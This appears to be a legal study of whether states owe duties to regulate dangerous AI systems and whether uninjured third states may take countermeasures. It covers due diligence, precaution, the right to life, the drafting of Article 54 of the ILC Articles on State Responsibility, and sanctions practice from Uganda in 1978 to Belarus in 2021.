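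This standard is harder to apply to AI than to climate change. The Court called the risk of significant harm to the climate "indisputably established", and it could draw standards from a detailed system of treaties. Researchers still disagree about how likely the worst outcomes from AI are, and few international standards cover how a government should supervise an AI laboratory. State A could defend light regulation as a reasonable choice under that uncertainty, but it could not defend doing nothing about an attack in progress.

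### Danger without harm

Suppose the system has attacked nobody, but experts think it could. Whether A is already in breach depends on which line of authority applies.

The environmental cases favour C. In the pulp mills case, the ICJ found a breach of procedural duties but not of the substantive duty, because harm had not been proved. Many lawyers took this to mean that harm was necessary for a breach of the substantive duty. Brunnée thinks the climate opinion cleared this up by treating damage as unnecessary, and she concludes that merely failing to assess the risk could be a breach.

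The general law of responsibility is less helpful. Under Article 14 of the Articles on State Responsibility, a state breaches a duty to prevent an event only when the event occurs. The ICJ applied that rule in 2007, holding that a state can breach its duty to prevent genocide only if someone commits genocide. The two positions are compatible if some duties are to prevent a particular event and others are to take continuous care over a hazardous activity. A duty to supervise an AI laboratory looks more like the second kind. But it is uncertain whether customary law contains a duty of continuous care outside environmental law, and C would be relying on the kind of transfer that Oyarzábal warned about.

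If harm does occur, it probably has to be significant. The 2001 articles on prevention cover only harm through the "physical consequences" of an activity. That would include a hospital losing its ventilators, but may not include an AI agent that only copies some passwords. According to Oyarzábal, several governments argued in the climate proceedings that due diligence has a lower threshold and applies beyond environmental damage. The law is unsettled on this point, but if they are right, intrusions like those of 2026 could count.

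Causation matters mainly to B. International Law Blog's *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026) distinguishes factual causation, which asks whether the harm would have happened without the conduct, from legal causation, which asks whether the link was direct and foreseeable enough to justify responsibility. B would need to prove both to win compensation. A might reply that nobody could have foreseen what an autonomous system would do. C can avoid this problem by asking only that A stop breaching its duty.

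### Precaution and the right to life

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) makes the fullest argument that states must regulate dangerous AI before it does harm. It addresses the risk that AI could cause human extinction. It starts from the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone action against serious or irreversible damage. It then uses the right to life to turn that principle into a duty on each state to regulate.

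The argument's first premise is that precaution is part of general international law. Many environmental treaties include it, and in 2011 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw a trend towards making it customary law. However, a World Trade Organization panel had found in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised the principle as general or customary law. The ICJ's climate opinion has weakened that objection in environmental matters by treating precaution as an integral part of due diligence.

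The argument also requires the precautionary principle to apply beyond the environment. Druzin and colleagues point out that states also apply it to chemicals, biotechnology and food safety, and that the environmental declarations of 1972 and 1992 were meant to protect human life. They acknowledge the contrary view of the scholar Arie Trouwborst, who concluded in 2007 that the principle covers only the environment in general international law. This part of the argument is weak because a treaty on food safety shows only what its parties agreed about food. Establishing a rule for every new technology would take many such treaties and some evidence that states regard precaution as a general duty.

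It is also unclear whether precaution requires states to act or only permits them to. James Crawford described a reading on which precautionary regulation is justified when the evidence is unclear. That reading would protect A from trade claims if A chose to restrict AI, but it would not help C, which must show that A was obliged to act. Druzin and colleagues find support for an obligation in European cases and in the law of the sea, where a state must not ignore "plausible indications of potential risks". They also want developers to have to prove that their systems are safe, but concede that this idea lacks sufficient international support. The ICJ declined to reverse the burden of proof in the Pulp Mills case.

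Druzin and colleagues cite as evidence of the danger a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought that AI could cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war. Critics such as the law professor John McGinnis reply that the benefits of AI are certain and the danger speculative, so governments should wait until they know more. Druzin and colleagues answer by citing Cass Sunstein, a well-known critic of strong precaution who accepts it for catastrophic risks whose probability nobody can estimate. This is a good policy argument but a weaker legal one, because Sunstein was recommending how governments should regulate.

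The rest of the argument relies on the right to life. Under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, states must protect people from threats to life as well as refrain from killing them. The Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, said in a 2019 comment that this covers reasonably foreseeable threats even if nobody dies. The threat need not come from a human being, since the European Court of Human Rights has applied the duty to protect life to a natural disaster. States are also responsible for controlling private companies through licensing, supervision and enforcement.

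Other authorities require a more definite danger. In *Osman v United Kingdom*, about a family whom the police had failed to protect from an attacker, the European Court required a "real and immediate risk" to life. Druzin and colleagues reply that *Osman* concerned threats to particular people, and that the Court has been less strict about dangerous activities such as a waste dump or a reservoir near homes. But the dangers of dumps and reservoirs are familiar, unlike those of advanced AI. Druzin and colleagues also rely on a 2022 decision in which the Human Rights Committee considered the effects of rising seas on Australian islanders ten to fifteen years ahead. But the Committee found no violation of the right to life, partly because there was still time to protect the islands. Its 2019 comment endorsed precaution, but in a passage on the environment.

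Each extension is arguable, but the conclusion requires all of them, so the duty to regulate against extinction is more a proposal for developing the law than a statement of existing law. C needs far less in the hospital case, where the danger is known and the harm has begun, because A's ordinary duty of care is enough without any appeal to precaution. The extended argument matters most to a state that wants to act before a system does any damage. Even then, it establishes only that A must regulate, and C must still show that A owes this duty to all states.

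### The analogy with the global commons

C could begin with the climate opinion. The analogy works only if a dangerous AI system threatens something that states share as they share the atmosphere.

The internet is not a very good candidate, because most of its servers and cables stand on some state's territory and belong to somebody, and the hospital computers are plainly B's concern. The analogy is better for a system that could spread through networks anywhere or help someone start a pandemic. Governments have described such dangers as common to all states. Britain's deputy prime minister told the UN General Assembly in 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. A statement about priorities shows shared concern but is little evidence that states accept a legal duty to one another.

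The wording of the climate opinion is also against C. In *When Custom Binds All States* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), the law professor Markus Gehring quotes the Court's formal conclusion on custom, which concerns protection from greenhouse gas emissions. Brunnée goes further and says it "stands to reason" that states owe all harm-prevention obligations to everyone. Taken alone, the remark would cover AI, but she probably means every component of the environmental duty, since she is writing about the environment and goes on to mention risk assessments and cooperation. As she also notes, all the Court's earlier judgments on prevention came from disputes about harm between neighbours, and the climate opinion was the first to describe the duty as owed to all.

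C might answer, correctly, that A cannot contain the system for B's sake without containing it for everyone's. But a factory that filters its waste also protects every country downstream, and lawyers would normally say that its government owes each of them a separate duty. C therefore has to show that states share the interest at stake, not only that one measure would protect them all. It could plausibly do so for a system that nobody can confine to one country. A system that attacks only hospitals in B is closer to the case of the polluted river. If a danger does reach every state, all of them may count as injured, and C would then not need the disputed right.

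### Basic human rights

C has firmer authority for a duty owed to all if it relies on human rights, because the ICJ included the basic rights of the human person among its examples of such duties in 1970. If patients die in B's hospitals, the right to life is at stake, and Druzin and colleagues regard that right as customary law because states recognise it universally. Parties to the Covenant also have a treaty argument, because the Human Rights Committee said in 2004 that every party has a legal interest in every other party's performance of its obligations. The UN human rights office has recently told states to assess and prevent the human rights risks of AI throughout a system's life, including its development and sale, according to CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*.

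For this to help C, A must have owed the duty to people outside its own territory. In a 2017 opinion on the environment, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights accepted that states owe such a duty to people harmed abroad by activities under their authority or control. The Human Rights Committee has taken a similar position. The European Court of Human Rights has been more cautious. In 2024 it dismissed a claim by young people in Portugal against 32 other states over their emissions, because the applicants were not within those states' jurisdiction. A host in Europe would cite that decision.

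The duty to take care must also fall under the basic rights that concern all states. A ban on arbitrary killing clearly does, but it is less clear that a duty to supervise software companies does, even though the supervision may save lives. The Habré case offers some support, since Senegal's duty to investigate was a similar supporting duty. But that ruling covered only the Convention against Torture, so C would need a similar result under the Covenant or customary law.

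The argument also faces an objection of principle. If careless regulation that leads to deaths abroad always breaches a duty owed to all, then so does lax inspection of a chemical plant when a leak kills people across the border. Few governments would accept that every other state has a legal interest in such an accident. C would do better to limit its claim to cases where a host knows that a system is killing people, or is about to, and could stop it but refuses. The host then comes close to tolerating the deaths. The argument is much weaker if the system steals data or damages businesses without endangering anyone.

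### Peremptory norms

With the gravest crimes, it is easy to show that the duty is owed to all but much harder to establish the facts. Suppose an armed group in state A uses an AI system to find and kill members of an ethnic minority in state B, and A's government knows but leaves the system running. The ban on genocide is a peremptory norm, and the Genocide Convention also requires its parties to prevent the crime. In 2007 the ICJ held that a state must act once it learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk of genocide, and that how much it must do depends largely on its capacity to influence those responsible. A's government has considerable influence if it can cut off the group's computing power.

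If the user is another government instead of an armed group, A may also be responsible for assisting it. Article 16 of the Articles on State Responsibility covers a state that knowingly helps another state commit a wrongful act. The relation between Article 16 and due diligence is unsettled, and Oyarzábal asked the Commission to examine it.

This argument depends on a person committing a crime. Genocide requires an intention to destroy a group, and a crime against humanity requires a widespread or systematic attack directed against civilians. A system that malfunctions and disables hospitals does not meet either definition on its own, however many people die. The argument therefore covers deliberate misuse but not accidents or loss of control, which are central to the concerns Druzin and colleagues describe.

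C could try to avoid this limit by arguing that the duty to prevent catastrophic harm is peremptory. This argument has a little support, since the Inter-American Court has given peremptory status to duties to protect the climate, as Gehring recounts. The ICJ did not follow it, and Judge Tladi criticised the ICJ for not explaining how peremptory norms relate to duties owed to all. If the ICJ would not take that step for the climate, where it thought the danger beyond dispute, it is unlikely to do so soon for AI. C does not strictly need the duty to be peremptory, since a duty can be owed to all without being peremptory.

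### Existing and future treaties

C would not need to argue about custom if a treaty bound both A and C and protected a common interest. The Genocide Convention and the Covenant may meet these conditions in the cases they cover. The Council of Europe's framework convention, adopted in May 2024, is the first binding treaty specifically on AI. Its aim is to keep AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

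C could probably show that the parties to the framework convention share an interest in its performance, since human rights treaties are the standard example of treaties that create such an interest. It would have more trouble showing a breach. According to the convention's explanatory report, the drafters deliberately wrote the principles in very general terms. Article 16 requires each party to assess the need for a moratorium or ban on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A party that made the assessment and decided against a ban would seem to have complied. Druzin and colleagues add that the convention does not specifically address the risk of extinction.

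A new treaty could be much clearer. It could define the systems it covers, require hosts to license and inspect them, and state that each party owes these duties to all the others. C could then cite the treaty instead of arguing by analogy. The obvious weakness is that a government that wants to host a dangerous system can refuse to join.

Even so, a widely accepted treaty might affect states outside it. The ICJ held in the climate opinion that custom still binds states that have not joined the climate treaties. Gehring points out that a state outside the treaties that does not cooperate with the parties must show that its policies meet the customary standard. An AI treaty could similarly raise expectations of outsiders, but only if custom already obliges them to control dangerous systems. If the host owes that customary duty only to its victim, C's interest under the treaty would give C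 no claim against a host that had not joined.

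## The drafting record of Article 54

In August 2000 the International Law Commission had a draft that would have let C suspend its air treaty with A in some circumstances. A year later it had replaced that draft with Article 54, which neither grants nor denies that right. Lawyers on both sides cite the exchanges in between as evidence of what the law was.

### From crimes to serious breaches

Roberto Ago, an Italian lawyer, was the Commission's special rapporteur on state responsibility from 1963 to 1979 and prepared the drafts it debated. He thought that some duties exist in the public interest and that breaches of them belong in a separate category. In 1976 the Commission adopted his draft Article 19, which divided wrongful acts into ordinary "delicts" and "international crimes".

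The Commission's first complete draft, finished in 1996, kept the crimes and defined an injured state very broadly. According to the United Nations' *Summary record of the 14th meeting* (2000), the Commission's chairman, Chusei Yamada, told governments that this definition would have let many states claim to be injured and use every remedy in the draft, which included countermeasures. A United Nations record of the Commission's debate in 2000 shows a member objecting that third states could have taken countermeasures over any breach of an individual's human rights.

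James Crawford, who became rapporteur in 1997, narrowed the definition of an injured state. He also replaced "crimes" with "serious breaches", because the older word had divided both the Commission and governments. A state like C might have counted as injured under the 1996 draft, but under the narrower definition it had only a legal interest. The Commission therefore had to decide separately whether such a state could take countermeasures.

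Crawford thought a third state should be able to take countermeasures, at least after "a gross and well-attested breach". Dawidowicz's *Third-party countermeasures* recounts Crawford's reasons, which concerned what the law should be. He admitted that existing law did not clearly support the idea. But he thought that rules built around one wrongdoer and one victim could not deal with gross violations of human rights, and that the Security Council could not be relied on to fill the gap. He also feared that states with no peaceful means of enforcement would come under pressure to intervene in worse ways. Bruno Simma, a German member, agreed, also on policy grounds. He argued that workable rules on peaceful measures would make another intervention like the one in Kosovo less likely.

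### The draft of 2000

Draft Article 54 had three paragraphs. Under paragraph 1, a third state could take countermeasures at the request and on behalf of an injured state. The injured state had to be entitled to take countermeasures itself, and the wrongdoer had to owe the breached duty to the third state too, but the breach did not have to be serious. In the hospital case, C could have stopped A's flights if B had asked it to and A owed its duty to C as well as to B.

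Paragraph 2 allowed any state to take countermeasures after a serious breach, in the interest of those whom the duty protected, without a request from an injured state. A breach was serious if the duty was owed to the international community as a whole and was essential for protecting its fundamental interests, the state's failure to fulfil it was gross or systematic, and the failure risked substantial harm to those interests. The paragraph mattered most where a government abused its own people, since there might then be no injured state to make a request. C would have struggled to establish a serious breach based on one system's attack on one country's hospitals.

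Paragraph 3 required states taking countermeasures at the same time to cooperate so that their measures met the ordinary conditions for countermeasures, both individually and together. For example, ten states could not each impose a modest measure if the combined effect was out of proportion to the breach.

### The governments' comments

The Commission sent the draft to governments in August 2000, before it had written a revised commentary. Governments replied in writing and in the Sixth Committee, the UN General Assembly's legal committee.

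Britain, China, Cuba, Israel, Japan, Mexico and the United States wanted the provision deleted or replaced by one that left the question open. Christian Tams (2002), in *All's Well That Ends Well*, quotes Japan's comment that paragraph 2 went far beyond the "progressive development" of the law and was better described as "innovative" or "revolutionary". Progressive development is the Commission's term for proposing new rules rather than codifying existing ones. Cuba made the same complaint as Japan. China held that only an injured state may take countermeasures, and that the draft would give powerful states a further pretext for power politics. Britain and Israel thought the provision could destabilise treaty relations by creating a parallel way to respond to serious breaches, without the coordination that existing mechanisms had. The United States considered the law of state responsibility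 the wrong place to address such matters. It supported a British suggestion to leave the question open. Mexico rejected that suggestion because it wanted no provision at all.

More governments were worried about abuse. Botswana said that powerful states could use the draft against a weaker state they disliked "for other reasons". Tanzania called countermeasures a threat to small and weak states, and Greece called them an archaic notion that favoured the strong. Cyprus, Hungary, Iraq, Slovakia and South Korea had similar concerns. Several of these comments were about countermeasures in general, including those taken by injured states, so they are weak evidence of governments' views on third states in particular. Not all small states agreed. Dawidowicz notes that Mongolia regretted the loss of the draft in 2001 and said that, as a small state, it would have liked to keep the option.

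The worry about abuse remained in the final commentary. The International Law Commission's *Summary record of the 2706th meeting* (2001) shows that Robert Rosenstock, the American member, tried to delete a sentence saying that inequalities between states make countermeasures easier to abuse, but Simma and several others insisted on keeping it.

A further objection concerned the Security Council, which can order sanctions under the UN Charter. Mexico thought the draft encroached on the Council's authority. Iran wanted the United Nations to coordinate any collective countermeasures, and Greece wanted states to refrain from acting alone once the Council had taken up a matter. Algeria, according to a United Nations record, had difficulty with giving a right to react to groups of countries "acting outside any institutional framework". Russia opposed paragraph 1, which allowed countermeasures at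 the request of any injured state, because it thought they would let the big powers play international policeman. But it seemed to accept countermeasures after serious breaches, and could probably have accepted a narrower paragraph 2.

The remaining governments accepted the draft to varying degrees. Spain called it correct, Chile and Costa Rica agreed that uninjured states could take countermeasures, and Italy wanted the provision to go further. South Africa spoke in favour on behalf of the Southern African Development Community. France and Australia asked for improvements or clarification. The Netherlands accepted the draft but called it innovative. Argentina regarded the provision as progressive development and wanted third states to face stricter limits than injured states. Germany thought that states only indirectly affected should have fewer options. Jordan did not oppose the idea but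 considered it new and in need of more thought. Poland saw both a trend towards such measures and important opposition to them, and wanted the international community to have some control over their use.

### The attack in the Commission and the British proposal

Ian Brownlie, a British member, was the Commission's fiercest critic of third-state countermeasures. He argued in 2001 that they were incompatible with the UN Charter and might eventually extend to the use of force. In his view, lawyers had "completely invented" the category after the event, out of the selective and inconsistent practice of a few mainly Western states. Those states had not always described their actions as countermeasures, and he saw no sign that they thought the law entitled them to act.

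Brownlie's fear about force is the weaker part of his argument, since the draft held third states to the ordinary conditions for countermeasures, which exclude force. His point about the evidence is harder to answer, because a lawyer who labels an old embargo a countermeasure shows only that it would fit the category, not that the government that imposed it claimed a right to take countermeasures.

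In his last report, Crawford summarised the governments' comments as saying that draft Article 54, and especially paragraph 2, had "no basis in international law and would be destabilising". He gave way and took up Britain's proposal for a saving clause, a provision that leaves a question open. Dawidowicz attributes the retreat mainly to strong opposition from a handful of influential states and to the risk that the dispute would prevent the Articles as a whole from being approved. Tams adds that even governments that had used such measures themselves warned that such a controversial provision could endanger the project, which had by then taken more than forty years.

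The International Law Commission's *Summary record of the 2683rd meeting* (2001) gives the members' reactions. Maurice Kamto of Cameroon welcomed the deletion because he thought the draft did not match state practice. Simma regretted it but preferred giving up the draft to risking the rest of the text, and John Dugard of South Africa also accepted the exchange. James Kateka of Tanzania, who opposed all countermeasures, complained that the saving clause reintroduced the deleted idea "through the back door". Another member called it "a non-law clause rather than a saving clause" and blamed the threats of a few conservative states, but he thought the Commission had left the question open for the future.

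In December 2001 the General Assembly took note of the Articles and commended them to governments. It did so without a vote, so governments never had to vote for or against Article 54.

### The text

Article 54 provides that the chapter on countermeasures "does not prejudice the right of any State" with a legal interest under Article 48 "to take lawful measures" against the wrongdoing state. The measures must aim to end the breach and secure reparation for the injured state or those the duty protects.

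Articles 49 to 53 mention only injured states, so a reader might infer that no other state may take countermeasures. The opening words of Article 54 are meant to rule out that inference. A therefore cannot argue that C lacks the right to take countermeasures just because the chapter does not grant it.

Article 54 drops most of the conditions in the 2000 draft. It does not require a serious breach, a request from the injured state or coordination among the responding states. It applies to every duty in which Article 48 gives a state a legal interest, including duties owed only to the parties to a treaty. It could be this broad because it grants no rights. A request is mentioned only in paragraph 5 of the commentary, where the Commission observed that, when one state was identifiably the main victim, others had acted at its request and on its behalf.

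The Commission explained its decision in paragraph 6 of the commentary, which appears in *Countermeasures*. It called the law on countermeasures in the collective interest "uncertain" and described the practice it had reviewed, sanctions episodes between 1978 and 1998, as sparse and confined to a limited number of states. It found no clearly recognised entitlement "at present", and concluded that a provision on whether third states may take countermeasures would not be appropriate and that the saving clause "reserves the position". A can point out that the Commission looked for a right and did not find a clear one. C can reply that the Commission did not find a prohibition either, and expected the law to develop.

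Paragraph 7 explains that the Commission wrote "lawful measures" instead of "countermeasures" so as "not to prejudice any position" on what third states may do. "Lawful measures" covers whatever the law turns out to allow. Preserving a right to take countermeasures would have implied that third states had one, while preserving only their right to retorsion would have implied that they had no right to do more.

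### Three readings of "lawful measures"

On the narrowest reading, Article 54 covers only acts that are lawful anyway, such as cutting off voluntary aid. The word "lawful" in the article gives some support to this reading, since a countermeasure is an act that would ordinarily be unlawful. On this reading, C could refuse A new favours but could not break the air treaty.

This reading makes Article 54 almost redundant. Retorsion needs no excuse and falls outside the Articles, so a chapter on countermeasures could not have prejudiced it. That is not decisive, because the Commission sometimes kept provisions it did not strictly need, such as Article 59, which provides that the Articles do not affect the UN Charter. But "lawful" can also describe a countermeasure that the law excuses. A United Nations record from 2000 shows that the Commission's drafting committee considered describing countermeasures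 as "legitimate" or "lawful" in the general article on them, and left both words out because it could not agree on either. The members plainly did not think that "lawful countermeasure" was a contradiction. The narrow reading also conflicts with paragraph 7, because it would settle the question against third states.

Other readers think Article 54 leans towards permitting countermeasures by third states. It refers to "the right of any State", appears in the chapter on countermeasures, and replaced a draft that would have allowed them. Kateka's complaint about the back door reflects the same understanding. A delegate's comment in the Sixth Committee in 2001 may reflect it too. According to a United Nations record, the delegate described the clause as "recognizing" that states with a legal interest had the right to take lawful measures.

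This is weak evidence that Article 54 permits countermeasures by third states. Recognising a right to take lawful measures leaves open whether countermeasures are lawful, and the delegate had just welcomed that the provision no longer dealt with countermeasures. Kateka was warning against the clause, and opponents of a text often describe it as broader than it is. The replaced draft, if it shows anything, suggests that Article 54 does not permit them, since the Commission removed an express permission after governments objected to it.

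The neutral reading fits best, because it agrees with the explanation in the commentary and gives the clause an effect. Tams called the ambiguity "deliberate" soon after the drafting. He also disliked it, and thought that such a vague provision might as well have been left out. That is a little harsh, since without Article 54 the chapter's silence would have counted against C. Article 54 removes that argument but does nothing more for C.

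### Counting the comments

Scholars disagree about whether most governments would have accepted the draft of 2000. If they would have, the Commission gave way to a minority and its caution in 2001 is less persuasive. In 2002 Tams reported Crawford's summary of the governments' comments without disputing it, but he later concluded that Crawford had misread them. By his count, the governments that "expressly or by implication" accepted countermeasures by all states after serious breaches outnumbered the critics, and a majority would have found the provision acceptable. In a more recent count of the same comments, a majority either opposed the draft or feared that states would abuse it.

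The two counts differ mainly in how they classify governments that criticised the draft without rejecting it, or said nothing specific about it. The result depends on these governments because seven others clearly wanted the provision deleted or neutralised, and about as many, including Spain, Italy, Chile, Costa Rica, the Netherlands and South Africa, clearly accepted it. The statements by Guatemala and Denmark, for example, are not really votes for or against. Guatemala was troubled by countermeasures in general and did not mention third states. Denmark, speaking for the Nordic countries, asked for strong safeguards but made no specific comment on draft Article 54.

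Regional groups also make support harder to count. South Africa supported the draft on behalf of the Southern African bloc, which included Botswana and Tanzania, yet each of those two complained in its own name that countermeasures favour the strong. Counting by delegation gives one in favour and two worried, while counting the bloc's members puts Botswana and Tanzania on a long list of supporters.

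Tams's later view of what governments would have tolerated is the better one. A government that asks for safeguards on third-state countermeasures has usually accepted that some will be allowed, and Crawford's summary describes the seven opponents much better than it describes the other governments. But three of the seven were permanent members of the Security Council, and the Commission wanted to avoid a fight over its text in the General Assembly, so it may have judged the politics correctly even if it misjudged how many governments were opposed.

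The count matters less for C than it seems to, because a state can be willing to accept a new rule without believing that it already exists. The Netherlands, Argentina and Jordan did not oppose the draft, but all three treated it as new. Their comments help to show that a right could have formed later without much resistance from them, but are evidence against the claim that it existed in 2000. Similarly, a government can object on policy grounds, for fear of abuse, while believing that the law allows the measure. Most of the comments on existing law came from opponents. China, Israel and Mexico each said in some form that the draft had no basis in existing law, and no supporter said the opposite as clearly.

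### The record as evidence

The drafting record is good evidence that third states had no settled right to take countermeasures in 2001. Crawford wanted the right but conceded that the law did not clearly support it, and several governments that agreed with him described the draft as new. These admissions carry more weight than opponents' denials because they came from supporters of the rule. After reviewing state practice, the Commission also concluded that the law did not clearly support the right.

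The drafting record is weaker evidence that third states are prohibited from taking countermeasures. China urged the Commission to limit countermeasures to injured states, and the Commission chose not to. Its finding also depended on its survey of state practice, which Dawidowicz considers incomplete. If he is right, the law in 2001 may have been more favourable to third states than the Commission thought, although practice alone would not prove a right.

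The drafting record can show only where the law started, not what it is now. If C argues that the law has developed since then, it will have to show that the governments that objected in 2000 have changed their minds or become too few to matter. If a right has formed and A claims exemption from it as a persistent objector, a statement against draft Article 54 would show only that A objected early.

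## State practice from 1978 to 2021

The Commission based its 2001 finding on a short list of sanctions episodes, which *Countermeasures* describes in a paragraph each. An episode helps C only if states with no injury of their own broke a duty to the target and had no other excuse. To help a lawyer judge that, the table lists the breach the states alleged, who acted, which duty to the target they set aside, and the reason they gave at the time. It covers the Commission's eight episodes and two later ones. GATT is the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the main treaty on trade in goods.

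| Episode | Breach alleged | Who acted | Duty to the target set aside | Reason given at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uganda, 1978 | Genocide | United States | None named by the Commission | To dissociate the United States from genocide |
| Poland and the Soviet Union, 1981 | Repression under martial law, and Soviet pressure for it | United States; five European states against Poland's airline | Air agreements | To show strong feeling about the repression |
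| Argentina, 1982 | Seizure of the Falkland Islands | European Community members, Australia, Canada, New Zealand | GATT; agreements on textiles and on mutton and lamb | Britain's request; GATT's security exception |
| Suriname, 1982 | Crackdown on opposition | Netherlands | Treaty on development aid | Fundamental change of circumstances |
| South Africa, 1986 | Apartheid | United States | 1947 air agreement | To encourage reform |
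| Iraq, 1990 | Invasion of Kuwait | European Community members, United States | None named by the Commission | Response to the invasion, with Kuwait's consent |
| Yugoslavia, 1991 | Renewed fighting | European Community members | 1983 cooperation agreement | Fundamental change of circumstances |
| Yugoslavia, 1998 | Repression in Kosovo | European Community members | Air agreements | "Moral and political grounds" (Britain) |
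| Syria, 2011 | Violent repression | European Union, United States, Turkey, Arab League and others | Arguably, protection of state and head-of-state assets | To reduce the government's ability to repress |
| Belarus, 2021 | Diversion of an airliner to arrest a journalist | United States | 2019 air agreement | Response to the diversion |

### The early cases

Uganda is the weakest case. The US Congress banned all imports from Uganda and all exports of goods and technology to it. This was only retorsion unless a treaty required the United States to allow that trade. The law also aimed to dissociate the United States from Uganda's government, which is an odd aim for a countermeasure because a state can do that without trying to change the government's conduct.

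President Reagan's December 1981 measures against the Soviet Union (Reagan Library, 1981) included suspending all flights by the Soviet airline Aeroflot, postponing talks on a new grain agreement, and planning tighter controls on Soviet ships once a maritime agreement expired two days later. Postponing the talks and waiting for the maritime agreement to expire broke no obligation, but suspending Aeroflot's flights did, because the United States ignored the procedure in its 1966 air agreement with the Soviet Union.

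Reagan said little about the law. In a speech on 23 December, also held by the Reagan Library, he accused Poland of violating the UN Charter, the Helsinki accords and the Gdansk agreement with its own workers. Of these, only the Charter was a treaty. Six days later, when a reporter asked about the sanctions, he said they were meant to convey "how strongly we feel". The suspension of flights was at least reversible, and United Press International's *U.S., Poland Agree to Resume Air Service April 28* reported its end in 1985.

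The import bans against Argentina are better evidence, because they set aside specific trade promises. Western states relied on GATT's national security exception, although Spain and Brazil disputed that it applied. The European Community's agreements with Argentina on textiles and on mutton and lamb had no such exception. But Britain was an injured state and had asked for help, so the episode supports at most a right to act at a victim's request. In the hospital case, C could cite it only if B had asked C to act. The measures against Iraq have the same limit as evidence, since Kuwait had consented to them.

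### South Africa's landing rights

The American suspension of South African Airways flights is much closer to what C has in mind. It began as a proposal that would not have broken any treaty, because either side could end the 1947 air agreement on a year's notice, and the bill that reached the Senate floor required the Secretary of State to give that notice. The D.C. Circuit's *South African Airways v. Dole* (1987) recounts that Senators Paul Sarbanes and Nancy Kassebaum then proposed an amendment to stop the flights almost at once. Richard Lugar, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, opposed it because he thought it would violate the agreement. Sarbanes replied that South Africa had failed to pursue one of the agreement's objectives, promoting friendly understanding among peoples through air travel, and that the United States was therefore "working within the parameters of the agreement".

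Congress passed the amended bill over Reagan's veto. The State Department gave the required year's notice of termination on 10 October 1986, but the airline lost its permit on 16 November. The United States therefore did not perform the agreement for almost eleven months while it was still in force.

The airline sued and lost. The court held that Congress had intended an immediate suspension and that, in American law, a clear statute prevails over an earlier agreement. It did not decide whether the United States had breached the agreement. The government argued about jurisdiction, the political nature of the case and the meaning of the statute. It did not need to argue that apartheid excused a breach of international law, so its failure to do so was not a concession. But C cannot cite the case as an example of a state making that argument.

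Sarbanes's argument was weak. The agreement set out limited grounds for revoking an airline's permit, and it is hard to see how a general aim of goodwill could add another. The suspension was very probably a breach, as the Commission assumed. But the senator who called it a breach gave that as a reason to vote against it, and its sponsor denied that it was a breach. Neither is recorded as saying that the United States could break the agreement because of apartheid.

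The U.S. *Comprehensive Anti-Apartheid Act of 1986* resembles a countermeasure in some ways. It required the President to notify South Africa at once and to begin revoking the permit ten days after enactment. It also listed what South Africa had to do for the sanctions to end, including releasing Nelson Mandela, lifting the state of emergency and legalising banned parties. Kleczkowska (2025), in *The Legality of Unilateral Measures in Reaction to Human Rights Violations*, says there is no information on whether the United States met any of the conditions for countermeasures. That goes a little too far, since the Act's provisions amount to notice and something like a demand, though not an offer to negotiate.

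Congress also knew how to leave a treaty lawfully, since the same Act ended a tax treaty with South Africa "in accordance with its terms". For the air agreement, Congress gave notice but refused to wait for the notice period to end.

The suspension did little harm to the United States. The Associated Press's *S. Africa Air Rights End Sunday* reported that the airline flew to New York two or three times a week and that no American airline served South Africa. South Africa therefore had no American flights to stop in return. If C's own airline flies to A, A might respond to a suspension by stopping those flights.

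### The flight ban against Yugoslavia

In June 1998 the members of the European Union agreed to ban Yugoslav airlines because of the repression in Kosovo. In July Robin Cook, Britain's Foreign Secretary, spoke of the ban as already introduced, according to Hansard (1998), the record of Parliament. The Council of the European Union enacted the ban on 7 September in *Council Regulation (EC) No 1901/98* (1998), which accused Yugoslavia of serious violations of human rights and humanitarian law and revoked its airlines' operating permits.

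Most members stopped the flights the next day. Britain told Belgrade that its state airline could keep its seven weekly flights for a year, because a 1959 agreement required twelve months' notice. If Britain was telling Belgrade to respect its legal obligations, a spokeswoman asked, "how can we fail to observe our own international legal commitments?" (Butler 1998, *Britain blocks air sanctions on Serbia*).

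Germany had a similar agreement and took the opposite course. A senior source in Bonn told Butler that Germany would probably be sued, but that "for us it is a political decision". The source added that Germany considered EU decisions more binding than bilateral agreements. That might answer a complaint from another EU member, but not one from Yugoslavia, which had never agreed that EU decisions could override its treaties.

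Britain held out for about a week. Its partners were angry, the European Commission was considering legal action, and a newspaper had published a leaked Foreign Office memorandum questioning whether the sanctions were legal. On 16 September Cook announced an immediate ban. Butler's *Cook in Kosovo climbdown* (1998) reports the official explanation that the humanitarian situation now outweighed the legal requirement to honour the agreement. Castle's *Serbia retreat is the latest in Cook's tour de farces* (1998) attributes the decision more to politics, reporting that Greece was Britain's only ally and that Cook and Tony Blair had decided the position was becoming unsustainable.

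Britain said, in a justification the International Law Commission later quoted, that President Milosevic's worsening human rights record meant he had forfeited, "on moral and political grounds", his government's right to twelve months' notice. Forfeiture comes close to the reasoning behind countermeasures. But Britain called the grounds moral and political days after its own lawyers had advised that the treaty required notice. If it had thought the law entitled it to stop the flights, it would have had every reason to say so that week. The episode is good evidence that Britain would break a treaty over human rights abuses, and some evidence that it did not believe it had a legal right to do so.

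Eleven states outside the EU, among them Norway, Poland and Bulgaria, joined the Council of the European Union's *Declaration by the European Union* (1998) on the ban. Their support counts as practice in C's favour only if they had air agreements with Yugoslavia and stopped performing them. Yugoslavia protested that the measures were unlawful and discriminatory.

European airlines could still fly to Belgrade. FlightGlobal reported that Lufthansa had put larger aircraft on the route to meet demand and was accepting passengers who held the Yugoslav airline's tickets. This shows how a government can help its own companies while acting for the common good, though it does not prove a commercial motive.

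The ban was temporary, as a countermeasure must be. The EU suspended it from 22 March 2000, according to Hansard (2000), and repealed it that October. EU members had also frozen the funds of the Yugoslav and Serbian governments, and in 1999 they extended the freeze to Milosevic's associates and to companies acting for the two governments. The International Law Commission listed the freeze but did not name any duty that the freeze breached.

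### Suriname and Yugoslavia in 1991

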